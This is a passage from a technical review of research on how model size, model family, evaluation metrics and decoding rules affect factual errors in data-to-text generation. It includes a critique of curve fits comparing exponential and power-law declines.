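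The same group, Mahapatra and colleagues, later fitted curves to the scores of 19 models from three families. *Exponential Scaling of Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation with Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Mahapatra, Roy and Garain, 2025) extended the work to six families and three fine-tuning methods. In both studies, factual inconsistency fell as model size increased. The 19-model study again relied on AlignScore, SummaC-Conv and QAFactEval, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between these metrics and BARTScore.

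### Comparing models from different families

Size predicts errors much less reliably when the models come from different families. In the November study, T5-large, with 0.75 billion parameters, has a higher AlignScore than the 13-billion-parameter OPT model on E2E (0.765 to 0.700) and DART (0.705 to 0.671). BART-large is smaller still and does about as well as T5-large on E2E. OPT scores higher than T5-large on the other three datasets, most clearly on ViGGo (0.636 to 0.446). The smaller Llama 2 model has about half as many parameters as the largest OPT model but beats it on all five datasets by all four scores.

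There are several possible reasons. T5 and BART have an encoder, which reads the whole source before a separate decoder starts writing. OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 have only a decoder and treat the source as the beginning of a text to continue. The families also had different pretraining data, which for Llama 2 amounted to almost 2 trillion tokens. Because these factors vary together, the results can't show which matters most.

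Mahapatra and Garain instead point to the datasets, arguing that small models do well when there are many training examples and the vocabulary is limited. E2E has both, with nearly 37,000 examples and only 125 distinct tokens in all its sources. WebNLG fits their argument less well. It has slightly more examples than E2E, and its reference texts are less varied than DART's by their measure (distinct tokens divided by total tokens). Yet the largest OPT model beats T5-large on WebNLG, 0.815 to 0.721, and loses to it on DART.

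In the July study, T5-large beat the largest OPT and BLOOM models on all five datasets by BARTScore. Full fine-tuning may have helped it, but the November comparison, which used QLoRA throughout, shows that this can't be the only reason for T5's strong results. Mahapatra and Garain also wrote in July that Llama 2 is less faithful than T5-large, but their own figures don't support this. The smaller Llama 2 model scored higher than T5-large on every dataset except WikiTableText, and the larger one beat T5-large on two, lost on two and tied on one.

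Newer models show a similar pattern in a related task, answering questions about tables. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained three sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 to explain their answers step by step and cite the table cells behind each step. A separate model then estimated, from 0 to 1, how well the cited cells supported the steps.

| Family (billions of parameters) | After fine-tuning on examples | After further training that rewarded supported steps |
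|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 → 3 → 7) | 0.149 → 0.213 → 0.234 | 0.847 → 0.946 → 0.977 |
| Llama 3 (1 → 3 → 8) | 0.192 → 0.269 → 0.288 | 0.480 → 0.735 → 0.972 |

Scores rose with size in both families and at both stages. But after the full training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the Llama model with twice as many parameters. The kind of training mattered more than either size or family. The smallest Qwen model with the extra training scored 0.847, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model without it scored 0.288. The score used for testing was also the main part of the reward, as Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge, so some of the gain may come from fitting the scorer, and they had no human evaluation to check this. The score also drops when a statement is true of the table but cites the wrong cell, so the task is stricter than describing data.

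### Does size help when reference texts diverge from the source?

Mahapatra and Garain also reached conflicting conclusions in their two 2024 studies about source-reference divergence, the degree to which the reference text differs from the source. In both studies, they sorted test examples by divergence and found that scores generally fell as it increased. They concluded in July that small models cope better with divergence, but in November that large ones do.

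In the July study, divergence is 1 minus the fraction of distinct words in the source and reference text that appear in both. If the two texts contain 15 distinct words between them and share six, divergence is 0.6. The study split the examples into three groups by divergence and compared T5-base with the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model and both Llama 2 models. The larger models usually did better when divergence was low. When it was high, T5-base often matched or outperformed them, except in some cases on WikiTableText.

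This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because T5-base also differs from the other models in architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning method. Comparing T5-base with T5-large would have been a fairer test.

The November study did compare models within families, using the smallest and largest of T5, OPT and Llama 2. It also measured divergence differently. Mahapatra and Garain took the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divided its length by that of the longer text. They again subtracted the result from 1, but this time made five groups. They reported that the larger model in each family consistently did better, and concluded that larger models are less sensitive to divergence.

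"Consistently" is too strong. On WikiTableText as a whole, the largest OPT model scored below the smallest on three of the four measures, so it must have scored lower in at least one of the five groups. A larger model could also do better in every group without being less sensitive to divergence. For example, as divergence increases, a small model's score might fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and a large model's from 0.8 to 0.6, a drop of 0.2 for both.

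Another problem is that both measures of divergence count words rather than facts. One of the July examples describes a restaurant called The Waterman. The source lists it as family-friendly, but the reference text calls it child-friendly, which Mahapatra and Garain treat as a divergence. Three models, including T5-base, wrote "child friendly", while the largest Llama 2 model wrote "family friendly". Mahapatra and Garain took this as a sign that larger models may overlook divergence, but the source supports "family friendly". A text like this may score worse for not matching the reference text even though it contains no unsupported statement.

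### What human judges found

Mahapatra and Garain left human evaluation out of the July study, citing annotators' biases and differences in knowledge. For the November study, they asked three graduate students from different disciplines to judge 20 texts from each of six models on each of three datasets. The students compared each text with its source and answered yes or no to whether it contained incorrect or irrelevant facts, and the majority answer was used. Their agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table gives the share of texts judged to contain such facts.

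| Family (billions of parameters) | E2E | DART | WikiTableText |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (0.22 → 0.75) | 23% → 15% | 32% → 22% | 37% → 32% |
| OPT (2.7 → 13) | 19% → 16% | 25% → 22% | 18% → 14% |
| Llama 2 (7 → 13) | 12% → 12% | 15% → 17% | 21% → 17% |

The larger model did better in seven of the nine comparisons, and T5 improved most. On E2E, Llama 2 stayed at 12%. This fits the November scores much better than BARTScore, which fell for OPT and Llama 2 on E2E. The best family by AlignScore wasn't always the best according to the judges, though. On WikiTableText, Llama 2 has a much higher AlignScore than OPT, but the judges found fewer faulty texts from OPT at both sizes. They also found almost no difference between T5-large and the largest OPT model on E2E and DART, where T5-large has the higher AlignScore.

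With 20 texts per model, these percentages are very uncertain. If the true error rate is 23%, the standard error is √(0.23 × 0.77 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. The drop from 23% to 15% for T5 on E2E has a standard error of about 12 points if the two samples are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Pooling all nine comparisons gives 180 texts each for the smaller and larger models. The average error rate falls from 22.4% to 18.6%, a drop of 3.9 points with a standard error of about 4. Even the pooled figures are only weak evidence that larger models make fewer errors.

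The percentages also don't fit the method the study describes. A majority vote on 20 texts can produce only multiples of 5%, but 15 of the 18 figures are not multiples of 5. Averaging the 60 individual judgements instead would account for some of them, such as 23% and 32%, but not for 14%, 16%, 19% or 21%. Either the samples were larger than the study describes or the percentages were calculated differently. Even with 100 texts per model, the standard error of T5's improvement on E2E would be between 5 and 6 points, so a drop of 8 points would not be conclusive.

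In *UnifiedSKG*, an older evaluation, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5-base, T5-large and the larger T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on a range of tasks with structured input. Eight of the authors judged 100 outputs per model for each text-generation task. On DART, they rated 90.7% of T5-base's texts as correct, 91.7% of T5-large's and 87.7% of T5-3B's. On ToTTo, where models describe highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table, the figures were 78.7%, 80.0% and 81.3%. With samples of 100, differences this small could be due to chance, and Xie and colleagues marked none of them as statistically significant.

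The ratings also counted missing information and bad grammar as errors, so they don't isolate unsupported statements, but Xie and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Added information was rare except on ToTTo, where the models tended to mention cells outside the highlighted area. Missing information and contradictions were more common, and improvements generally came from fewer contradictions. Xie and colleagues also noticed that T5-3B's wording was more varied and creative, and that on DART it sometimes summarised facts where the smaller models copied them. In one of their examples, a rating of "5 out of 5" became "low". Unless that is a misprint, the largest model turned the best possible rating into a bad one. Copying the source would have avoided this mistake.

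## Why do two sets of scores give opposite answers?

Differences in fine-tuning can't fully explain why the two 2024 studies reached opposite conclusions. Mahapatra and Garain used QLoRA in both studies for OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the families in which the July study's BARTScore mostly fell as the models got larger. The other possible explanations are the scores and the decoding rule.

### BARTScore and unusual wording

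BARTScore rests on the idea that a good text should be easy to generate from the text it describes. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, give a first text to the language model BART and record the probability that BART assigns to each token of a second text. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities. In July, Mahapatra and Garain turned it back into a probability by multiplying the token probabilities p₁ to pₙ and taking the nth root:

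BARTScore = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The first text was the source, written out as a line of text, and the second was the model's description.

Suppose a source lists The Vaults as a pub in the city centre. One model outputs "a riverside pub", which is false, and another outputs "a downtown boozer", which is true but oddly worded. The table gives invented probabilities, with one token per word for simplicity.

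| Description | First four words | Fifth word | Sixth word | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Vaults is a riverside pub | 0.9 each | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| The Vaults is a downtown boozer | 0.9 each | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

The false description scores more than three times as high because two rare words lower the score more than one wrong word does. BARTScore gives the word that states the location no more weight than "is" or "a". Yuan and colleagues tried three other weightings, including one that ignored very common words, but none worked better than equal weights.

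The differences in the July study are small enough for wording to explain them. Even OPT's fall on E2E, from 0.057 to 0.050, means only that a 20-token description is about 14 times less likely under BART. One unexpected synonym per description could cause that drop. Factual errors could too, but there would have to be many of them. Even if each error made a text a thousand times less likely, an extra 38% of descriptions would have to contain one. Fewer would be enough if the errors were long phrases, such as an invented landmark, because every unlikely word lowers the score.

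Wording can explain the trend only if larger models also choose words to which BART assigns a lower probability given the data. There is some indirect evidence that they do. On WebNLG, BLEU rose with size in all five families, so the larger models wrote more like the human references, while BARTScore fell in four of the five. People rarely repeat the labels in a database, so a model that imitates them well will move away from the source's phrasing. But imitating people could also mean copying the facts they added, in which case the lower BARTScore would reflect content the data doesn't support. Mahapatra and Garain did not report which tokens lowered the scores.

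BARTScore responds to facts as well as wording. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 373 source sentences from news articles, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The basic version gave the correct sentence the higher score 68% of the time. After further training on news summaries, this rose to 84%, about the same as human judges. The version Mahapatra and Garain used, which was also trained on paraphrases, got 79%. Yuan and colleagues say the score dropped because a summary isn't normally a paraphrase of the whole document. A short description that covers every attribute is closer to a paraphrase, so the paraphrase training may do less harm when scoring such descriptions.

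### How the other scores look for support

The November scores measure whether a trusted text, called the context, supports another text, called the claim. SummaC-Conv does this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program splits both texts into sentences and estimates the probability that each claim sentence follows from each context sentence. In the paper's example, the probabilities that the first claim sentence follows from each of four context sentences are 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00. A simpler version of the score keeps only the highest, 0.98. SummaC-Conv counts how many of the probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges, then uses weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples to combine the counts into a score for that sentence.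 The final score is the average over the claim's sentences.

The counting step protects against a single mistaken high value in a long document. It helps little in data-to-text generation, where a reference text is often one sentence. With one sentence, only one of the 50 counts is above zero. For this reason, Laban and colleagues left SummaC-Conv out of their tests with undivided documents.

A correct description can also score badly because it combines facts from two sentences of the reference. For example, if the reference is "The Vaults is a pub. It is in the city centre", neither sentence alone entails "The Vaults is a pub in the city centre". Laban and colleagues recognised this weakness in their method.

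AlignScore processes more of the context at once. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the context into chunks of about 350 tokens and the claim into sentences. A model called RoBERTa, trained on data from seven language tasks, estimates how well each chunk supports each sentence. AlignScore takes the highest value for each sentence and averages these values. All the reference texts in these datasets are short enough that one chunk usually holds the whole text, so AlignScore can handle the combined sentence about The Vaults. For a one-sentence description, the score is then a single estimate from RoBERTa.

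QAFactEval uses questions. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, illustrate the approach with a document stating that the Knicks beat the Rockets and a summary stating that they beat the Bucks. The program works in four steps:

1. It picks out noun phrases from the claim, such as "the Bucks".
2. For each phrase, it generates a question that the phrase answers, such as "Who did the Knicks beat?"
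3. A second model answers the question from the context, here with "the Rockets".
4. A third model rates how well the two answers match.

The program discards questions that can't be answered from the claim itself, since these are probably badly formed. A question scores zero if the context doesn't contain an answer. The final score is the average over the remaining questions, and its maximum in the November study was 5. Because the method selects noun phrases, it is better suited to checking a pub's name than whether the pub is family-friendly.

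UniEval puts a yes-or-no question about the text to a version of T5. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, compute the score as:

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. To teach the model about consistency, Zhong and colleagues used human summaries as correct examples and made incorrect ones by changing numbers, swapping names, replacing words with their opposites and cutting out parts of sentences. Mahapatra and colleagues used UniEval-Fact, the version for factual consistency, in their 2025 study of how errors decline with model size.

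Named-entity overlap is the crudest of the scores. In November, Mahapatra and Garain used a program that finds the names of people, places and organisations in a claim and returns 1 if they also appear in the context and 0 if they don't. If the reference places The Vaults in the city centre, "The Vaults is a riverside pub" would probably still score 1, since "riverside" isn't a name. The score also doesn't check many other facts in E2E, such as price and suitability for families.

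### Source or reference text

The studies also differed in what they compared the descriptions with.

| Study | Measure | Compared with | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | BARTScore | Source | Beam search |
| November 2024 | SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, named-entity overlap | Reference text | Nucleus sampling |
| November 2024 | QAFactEval | Unclear | Nucleus sampling |
| November 2024 | Human judges | Source | Nucleus sampling |
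| 2025 | SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, QAFactEval, UniEval-Fact | Not specified | Nucleus sampling for the main results, three other rules in an appendix |

Mahapatra and Garain state in November that the context in data-to-text generation is "the reference text (or sometimes source data)", and they confirm that they used the reference text to measure named-entity overlap. For QAFactEval, they write that the program answers its questions from "the source text". That could mean the data, or it could repeat the usual description of the method, in which the source is the document being summarized. In the 2025 study, Mahapatra and colleagues define inconsistency as a failure to agree with the input data, but they don't say which text they gave the scoring programs.

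It makes sense to give the scoring programs a reference text, because they learned from ordinary sentences and a list of attributes or triples is unfamiliar to them. But the reference can differ from the data, a problem called source-reference divergence. If the data places The Vaults in the city centre, but the reference leaves this out and adds that it is near Raja Cuisine, a model loses marks for giving the location in the data and gains them for adding the landmark.

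This could produce the pattern in the two studies. If larger models are better at predicting what a human writer would add, their scores against the reference will rise even if they are no more faithful to the source, and their scores against the source may fall.

The July study allows a partial test because it includes several scores that compare the same texts with the reference. One is BERTScore, which matches the words of a description to the words of the reference by meaning. Between the smallest and largest model of each family, BERTScore rose in 18 of 25 comparisons, stayed the same in six and fell in one, whereas BARTScore fell in 16. The texts and the decoding rule were identical, so decoding can't explain the difference. It must come from what the scores compare or how they measure it. But BERTScore measures similar content rather than factual support, so this result doesn't show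 that AlignScore would have risen too.

The human judges in November compared the texts with the source and found slightly fewer errors from larger models, although that difference could be due to chance. Their finding is the main evidence that closeness to the reference doesn't fully explain why the two sets of scores disagree.

### Beam search and sampling

The decoding method can reverse the trend even when the same scores are used. In the appendix to their 2025 study, Mahapatra and colleagues repeated their experiments with greedy decoding, beam search and top-k sampling. Inconsistency fell as models grew under nucleus and top-k sampling, but rose with size on E2E and ViGGO under greedy decoding and beam search. In their figure captions, they report the reversal for the OPT and BLOOM families, mostly on E2E, and don't mention Pythia.

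They suggest two possible causes, which might work together. One is that greedy decoding and beam search may reinforce factual errors in the training data because they favour the most probable tokens. The other is that larger models may overfit because E2E and ViGGO each cover a single narrow subject. Overfitting means learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

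Neither idea fully explains the results. Errors in the training data affect small models too, so the first idea doesn't explain why larger models would repeat them more often. The second idea, overfitting, doesn't easily explain the Pythia results, because Pythia's largest model is almost as big as OPT's and should have overfitted too. Overfitting also happens during training, before anyone chooses a decoding rule, so it doesn't by itself explain why the same model looks worse under one rule than another.

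Random sampling could help explain the opposite answers. Some errors in sampled text occur because the model gives a wrong token the highest probability, and greedy decoding would make these too. Others occur because sampling happens to pick a less likely token that is wrong. Larger models often give the right token a higher probability, so they should make fewer of the second kind. For example, a small model might make the first kind in 10% of its texts and the second kind in another 15%, while a large model makes them in 13% and 3%. The share of texts with errors would then fall with size from 25% to 16% under sampling but rise from 10% to 13% under greedy decoding. No study has measured the two kinds separately, but if this account is right, larger models do better under sampling partly because they make fewer random errors, which greedy decoding avoids anyway.

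Decoding is therefore a plausible reason for some of the July results, which came from beam search that kept five partial texts at a time. OPT's large decline on E2E matches the 2025 appendix especially well. But decoding is unlikely to explain all the July results. Eight of the 16 declines in BARTScore were on E2E or ViGGO, but the other eight were on WebNLG, WikiTableText and DART, where Mahapatra and colleagues reported no reversal.

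No study isolates the cause of the disagreement, because the existing experiments changed the score, the comparison text and the decoding rule together. To isolate it, researchers would need to generate texts from the same fine-tuned models with both beam search and nucleus sampling, then compute BARTScore and the November scores against both the source and the reference. People would also have to check a large sample of the texts against the source.

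### How well the scores agree with people

Most of the evidence that these scores work comes from summaries of news articles. Laban and colleagues tested SummaC-Conv on six collections of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the article. SummaC-Conv reached 74.4% balanced accuracy, which gives the two labels equal weight, while named-entity overlap reached 56.8% and guessing would get 50%. Fabbri and colleagues used the same collections to develop and test QAFactEval, and reported an average improvement of 14% over earlier question-based methods.

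On another collection of news summaries, Zhong and colleagues found that UniEval's consistency score had a rank correlation of 0.45 with human ratings, compared with 0.38 for BARTScore. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score and the human ratings put the summaries in the same order. The researchers included data-to-text generation only to test whether UniEval could transfer to a task they hadn't trained it on.

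Checking a summary is different from checking text generated from data. A summary checker compares prose with prose and must find the relevant sentence in a long article. In data-to-text generation the source is short, but the checker has to recognize that "familyFriendly[yes]" supports "children are welcome", and good results on news summaries don't show that it can.

Yuan and colleagues tested BARTScore for data-to-text generation on 1,181 examples about restaurants and hotels. The version with paraphrase training had an average rank correlation of only 0.24 with human ratings, though this was better than BERTScore's 0.19. The ratings measured informativeness, or how well a text captures the key content, not factual errors. Yuan and colleagues also compared each text with the reference in both directions, instead of computing its probability from the data. Mahapatra and Garain therefore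 used BARTScore in a way that its developers had not tested for data-to-text generation.

The human evaluation in November allows a rough check of AlignScore. For the six models the students judged, the rank correlation between AlignScore and the share of texts without errors is 0.81 on E2E, 0.99 on DART and 0.60 on WikiTableText. These correlations are encouraging, especially since the students used the source, but they cover only six models, the human percentages are uncertain, and much of the agreement comes from large differences between families. Within families, AlignScore matched the students' judgment of whether the larger model was better in seven of nine comparisons. In one of the other two, the students found no difference.

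A high correlation across models doesn't mean that a score is reliable for individual texts. Even if the score has a 30% chance of being wrong about each description, its average over thousands of descriptions can still rank the models correctly, provided that the scoring mistakes affect all models equally. That condition can fail when wording or closeness to the reference changes with model size.

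### Scores that do not improve with size

Other tasks give further reason for caution. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined several kinds of automatic score on question answering and on dialogue in which replies must follow a given text. They used 37 models from five families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and five decoding rules. Many scores did not improve steadily as the models grew, and some got worse. On FaithDial, a dialogue dataset, model size had no significant effect on UniEval's consistency score (p = 0.49) or on the score from Critic, a program trained to detect unfaithful replies (p = 0.29).

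Kulkarni and colleagues write that only the ratings from GPT-4, a large language model they used as a judge, consistently showed an effect of size. But by their p-values, size also had a significant effect on four other scores in this test, on both datasets. This is compatible with their observation that many scores don't rise steadily, because a significant effect can be uneven or go in the wrong direction.

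The scores also agreed poorly with one another. On one set of human-labelled dialogues, UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's verdicts. UniEval's score did no better than chance on average across the labelled datasets. Two scores appeared to agree on more than 80% of cases in some dialogue data because both labelled every reply as unfaithful, which was usually the right answer there. High agreement between automatic scores is therefore weak evidence that they detect the same errors. For the same reason, the similar curves from four scores in the 2025 data-to-text study are not four independent confirmations.

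A change in behaviour can also look like a change in accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered a score based on similarity to the supplied text but raised the ratings from Critic and GPT-4. A milder version of this problem occurs when a model leaves facts out of a description of data. SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and QAFactEval check only what the description contains, so they don't directly penalise omissions.

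### Language models as judges

A language model can compare a description directly with its source, which avoids the problem of divergent references. Researchers can give it the attribute list and the description, then ask it to label the text as supported or unsupported. They can also ask it to mark the exact words that lack support, a method called span annotation. A good judge would mark nothing in "The Vaults is a downtown boozer" but would mark "riverside" in "The Vaults is a riverside pub". Marked words are easier for people to check than a score of 0.48, and they separate additions from contradictions.

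GPT-4 agreed with people best overall in Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison. They measured agreement with a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that were real errors with the share of real errors that were flagged. GPT-4 averaged 0.74, compared with 0.67 for Critic and a chance level of 0.50 to 0.56. Even GPT-4 was far from perfect, with scores ranging from 0.84 on one set of dialogues to 0.66 on question answering. A combination of five measures, including GPT-4, averaged 0.72 on a different scale.

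Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, so these figures probably understate how well a language model can judge in 2026. They also come from dialogue and question answering, where the source is prose rather than data. In data-to-text generation, a judge would have to settle ambiguous cases such as the "French pub". It would also need clear instructions to reject true statements that are absent from the source, since it might otherwise accept facts it learned in training.

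## Is the decline exponential or a power law?

If larger models do make fewer factual errors, the shape of the decline determines how much a developer gains from the next increase in size. Mahapatra and colleagues studied this shape in a February 2025 paper. They used eight Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters), six OPT models (125 million to 13 billion) and five BLOOM models (560 million to 7 billion). They fine-tuned each of the 19 models with QLoRA separately on five datasets (E2E, ViGGO, WebNLG, DART and WikiTableText), producing 95 fine-tuned models. They then scored the models' output with AlignScore, QAFactEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval-Fact, and measured factual inconsistency as how far each score fell short of perfect.

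Mahapatra and colleagues fitted both an exponential and a power law, the usual curve for loss, to 60 sets of points, one for each combination of three model families, five datasets and four scores. They concluded that factual inconsistency generally follows the exponential. Their main results use nucleus sampling, and an appendix repeats the analysis for three other decoding rules.

### The two curves

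Let x be the model's size in billions of parameters and y its factual inconsistency. The candidates are:

power law: y = A·x^α + B

exponential: y = C·e^(βx) + D

B and D are the floors. A is the inconsistency above the floor at 1 billion parameters, and C is the inconsistency above the floor at size zero. If inconsistency falls with size, α and β are negative and A and C are positive.

Each doubling of model size multiplies the part of the error rate above the floor by 2^α in the power law, while each additional billion parameters multiplies it by e^β in the exponential. Both curves have three adjustable constants, so extra constants can't explain why one fits better than the other.

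### How the three-stage test works

A curve can fit its data closely and still predict new points badly, so Mahapatra and colleagues first tested prediction, using five-fold cross-validation. They divided the points into five groups, fitted each curve to four groups and predicted the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. With one point per model, each round leaves out one of the five BLOOM models, or one or two of the eight Pythia models.

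They measured the prediction errors with the Huber loss, which for an error r and a chosen threshold δ is:

r² / 2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ × (|r| − δ/2) otherwise

Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a single bad prediction affects it less than it would affect an ordinary average of squared errors. At the common setting of δ = 1, a Huber loss of 0.0001 corresponds to an error of about 0.014 in predicted inconsistency, and a loss of 0.005 to an error of 0.1.

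The next stage is an F-test, which checks whether the curve fits the points better than a flat line at their average. The test divides the variation the curve explains by the variation it leaves unexplained, after adjusting both for the number of constants and points. The fewer models a family has, the more variation the curve must explain to pass. At the conventional 5% level, a curve with three constants has to explain about 70% of the variation among eight models, 86% among six, and 95% among five.

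Where both curves pass, Vuong's test compares them directly. For each language model, it calculates how probable the observed inconsistency is under each fitted curve and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The test selects a curve if the average of these logarithms is large compared with its standard error, which happens when most of them favour the same curve by similar amounts. Mahapatra and colleagues required a p-value below 0.005, meaning that two equally good curves would produce such a clear difference less than once in 200 tries.

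### Results by family and score

The table gives the outcome of Vuong's test for two of the four scores, with nucleus sampling.

| Family | SummaC-Conv | UniEval-Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (8 models) | Exponential on all five datasets | Exponential on all five datasets |
| OPT (6 models) | Exponential on all five datasets | Exponential on all five datasets |
| BLOOM (5 models) | Exponential on WikiTableText, no winner on the other four | Exponential on DART, power law on WikiTableText, no winner on the other three |

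The evidence for the exponential is strongest for Pythia, where its held-out loss is in several cases far lower than the power law's. On WikiTableText, scored with UniEval-Fact, the loss was 0.000045 for the exponential and 0.0042 for the power law. At δ = 1, these losses correspond to prediction errors of about 0.01 and 0.09. The difference was smaller on DART, scored with SummaC-Conv, where the prediction errors were about 0.03 and 0.05.

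The pattern is nearly as regular for OPT. ViGGO measured by AlignScore is an exception, where the power law did better. On WikiTableText measured by SummaC-Conv, Vuong's test favored the exponential, but neither curve could predict the inconsistency of the held-out models at all. Inconsistency can't exceed 1, yet the held-out loss was about 1,000 for the exponential and 5 × 10¹⁹ for the power law.

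Losses of that size probably come from leaving the smallest model in the family out of the fit. The remaining points may be nearly flat except for a higher one at the smallest remaining model, and a very steep curve can fit them well. If the fitted power law had an exponent of −10, the part above the floor would grow by a factor of almost 30,000 between OPT's two smallest sizes, from 350 million parameters down to 125 million. The F-test and Vuong's test use curves fitted to all six models, so they don't detect this failure.

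The curves fitted to BLOOM often failed the F-test. With SummaC-Conv, both curves passed only on WikiTableText. With UniEval-Fact, both passed on DART and WikiTableText, and only the exponential passed on ViGGO. Mahapatra and colleagues regard these failures as outliers, probably because the family has only five models. That is reasonable, since a curve fitted to five points has to explain much of the variation to pass. It also means BLOOM provides little support for either curve.

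The prediction stage and Vuong's test sometimes disagree. For Pythia on E2E, scored by SummaC-Conv, the power law predicted the hidden models better, with a loss of 0.00018 against 0.00034 for the exponential, but Vuong's test favored the exponential. For BLOOM on WikiTableText, scored by UniEval-Fact, the exponential predicted better, but Vuong's test favored the power law.

If we compare only their predictions, the exponential's advantage over the power law depends heavily on the model family. This table shows how often the exponential had the lower held-out loss. The nucleus sampling row covers SummaC-Conv and UniEval-Fact, and the other rows cover all four scores.

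| Decoding rule | Pythia | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Top-k sampling | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Greedy decoding | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Beam search | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The exponential predicts better for Pythia under every decoding rule. For OPT, it is clearly better under nucleus sampling but only slightly better under the other rules, and for BLOOM the power law predicts better under three of the four. In these 210 comparisons, the held-out loss was above 1 for the exponential 19 times and for the power law 12 times, so at least one prediction in each of those cases was far off.

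Mahapatra and colleagues summarise the appendix as showing that the exponential does better in nearly all cases for Pythia and OPT, which is roughly right by Vuong's test. The test favoured the power law in a few comparisons for OPT, including ViGGO by QAFactEval with greedy decoding and WebNLG by QAFactEval with top-k sampling, but in none for Pythia.

The exponential can fit better than the power law even when errors increase, because with a negative C the same formula describes a curve that rises and then levels off. With greedy decoding, OPT's inconsistency on E2E increased with size, and the exponential fit better by both QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv. Because these results describe an increase, they can't support the claim that errors decline exponentially.

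### The same comparison on loss

An exponential does not always fit better than a power law in such comparisons, which makes the preference for it here more meaningful. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a similar comparison for loss, using models trained on random walks, which are sequences made by moving at random between connected points of a graph. It fits a power law and an exponential, each with a floor, and compares their mean squared errors.

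When the amount of data was fixed and model size varied, the power law's error was 5 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's, with one exception. When model size was fixed and the amount of data varied, it was 50 to 100 times smaller. So the comparison can identify a power law, at least when the measurements are clean.

Loss and factual inconsistency therefore appear to follow different curves, but the two sets of experiments aren't closely matched. Predicting the next step of a random walk is far simpler than describing a table. Next-token loss also comes directly from training, whereas a consistency score comes from a separate program that makes its own mistakes. A better comparison would fit both an exponential and a power law to the loss and the inconsistency of the same fine-tuned models.

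### How fast the errors would disappear

Leaving out cases with wide margins of error, Mahapatra and colleagues found values of β between −1.8 and −0.6. These values make sense only per billion parameters, because they report that inconsistency falls quickly up to about 3 to 4 billion parameters and then stabilises. If β were per million parameters, the decline would be over before 10 million, which is smaller than any model they tested. If it were per 10 billion, inconsistency would still be falling steeply at 13 billion.

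The error above the floor halves each time model size increases by ln 2 / |β|, or about 0.693 / |β|. The table gives this increase for the reported range of β.

| β per billion parameters | Added size that halves the reducible part | Share left at 1 billion | Share left at 4 billion | Share left at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.16 billion | 55% | 9% | 1.5% |
| −1.2 | 0.58 billion | 30% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
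| −1.8 | 0.39 billion | 17% | 0.07% | Less than 0.001% |

The shares are fractions of C, the part above the floor at size zero. The decline is practically complete by 3 billion parameters at the fastest rate and by about 7 billion at the slowest. The three families differ in how well they cover this range. Pythia has six models below 3 billion parameters and two above, while BLOOM has only one model above 3 billion.

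An invented example shows how different the two curves can be. Suppose that inconsistency follows this exponential, which halves the part above the floor roughly every billion parameters:

y = 0.20 + 0.40 × e^(−0.7x)

For comparison, take a power law with the same floor that matches it at 70 million and 1 billion parameters:

y = 0.20 + 0.199 × x^(−0.245)

| Parameters | Exponential | Power law |
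|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| 410 million | 0.500 | 0.447 |
| 1 billion | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.256 | 0.354 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.203 | 0.324 |
| 12 billion | 0.200 | 0.308 |
| 70 billion | 0.200 | 0.270 |

Up to 1 billion parameters, the curves never differ by much more than 0.05, a gap that noisy scores could hide. The gap is clear at 2.8 billion and wider at 6.9 billion, so models between roughly 2 and 13 billion parameters are the most useful for telling the curves apart.

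The curves also differ at very small sizes. As size approaches zero, the exponential approaches 0.60, but the power law grows without limit and eventually predicts an impossible inconsistency above 1. A steeper power law exceeds 1 sooner as size shrinks. With an exponent of −1, a curve 0.199 above its floor at 1 billion parameters would be 2.84 above it at 70 million. A power law fitted to a family that includes a 70-million-parameter model therefore has to be shallow, unless inconsistency at larger sizes is already close to the floor. The exponential can more easily fit a family whose smallest models all score about equally badly.

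### Why exponential decay means a plateau

The fitted exponential curve predicts fast improvement among small models and then a plateau at D, so very large models would still make mistakes. In the example, going from 2.8 to 12 billion parameters lowers inconsistency by 0.056, but going from 12 to 70 billion lowers it by less than 0.0001. Under the power law, that second step lowers it by 0.038. With the same floor, a developer with a 12-billion-parameter model would therefore have more reason to build a larger one if the power law were true.

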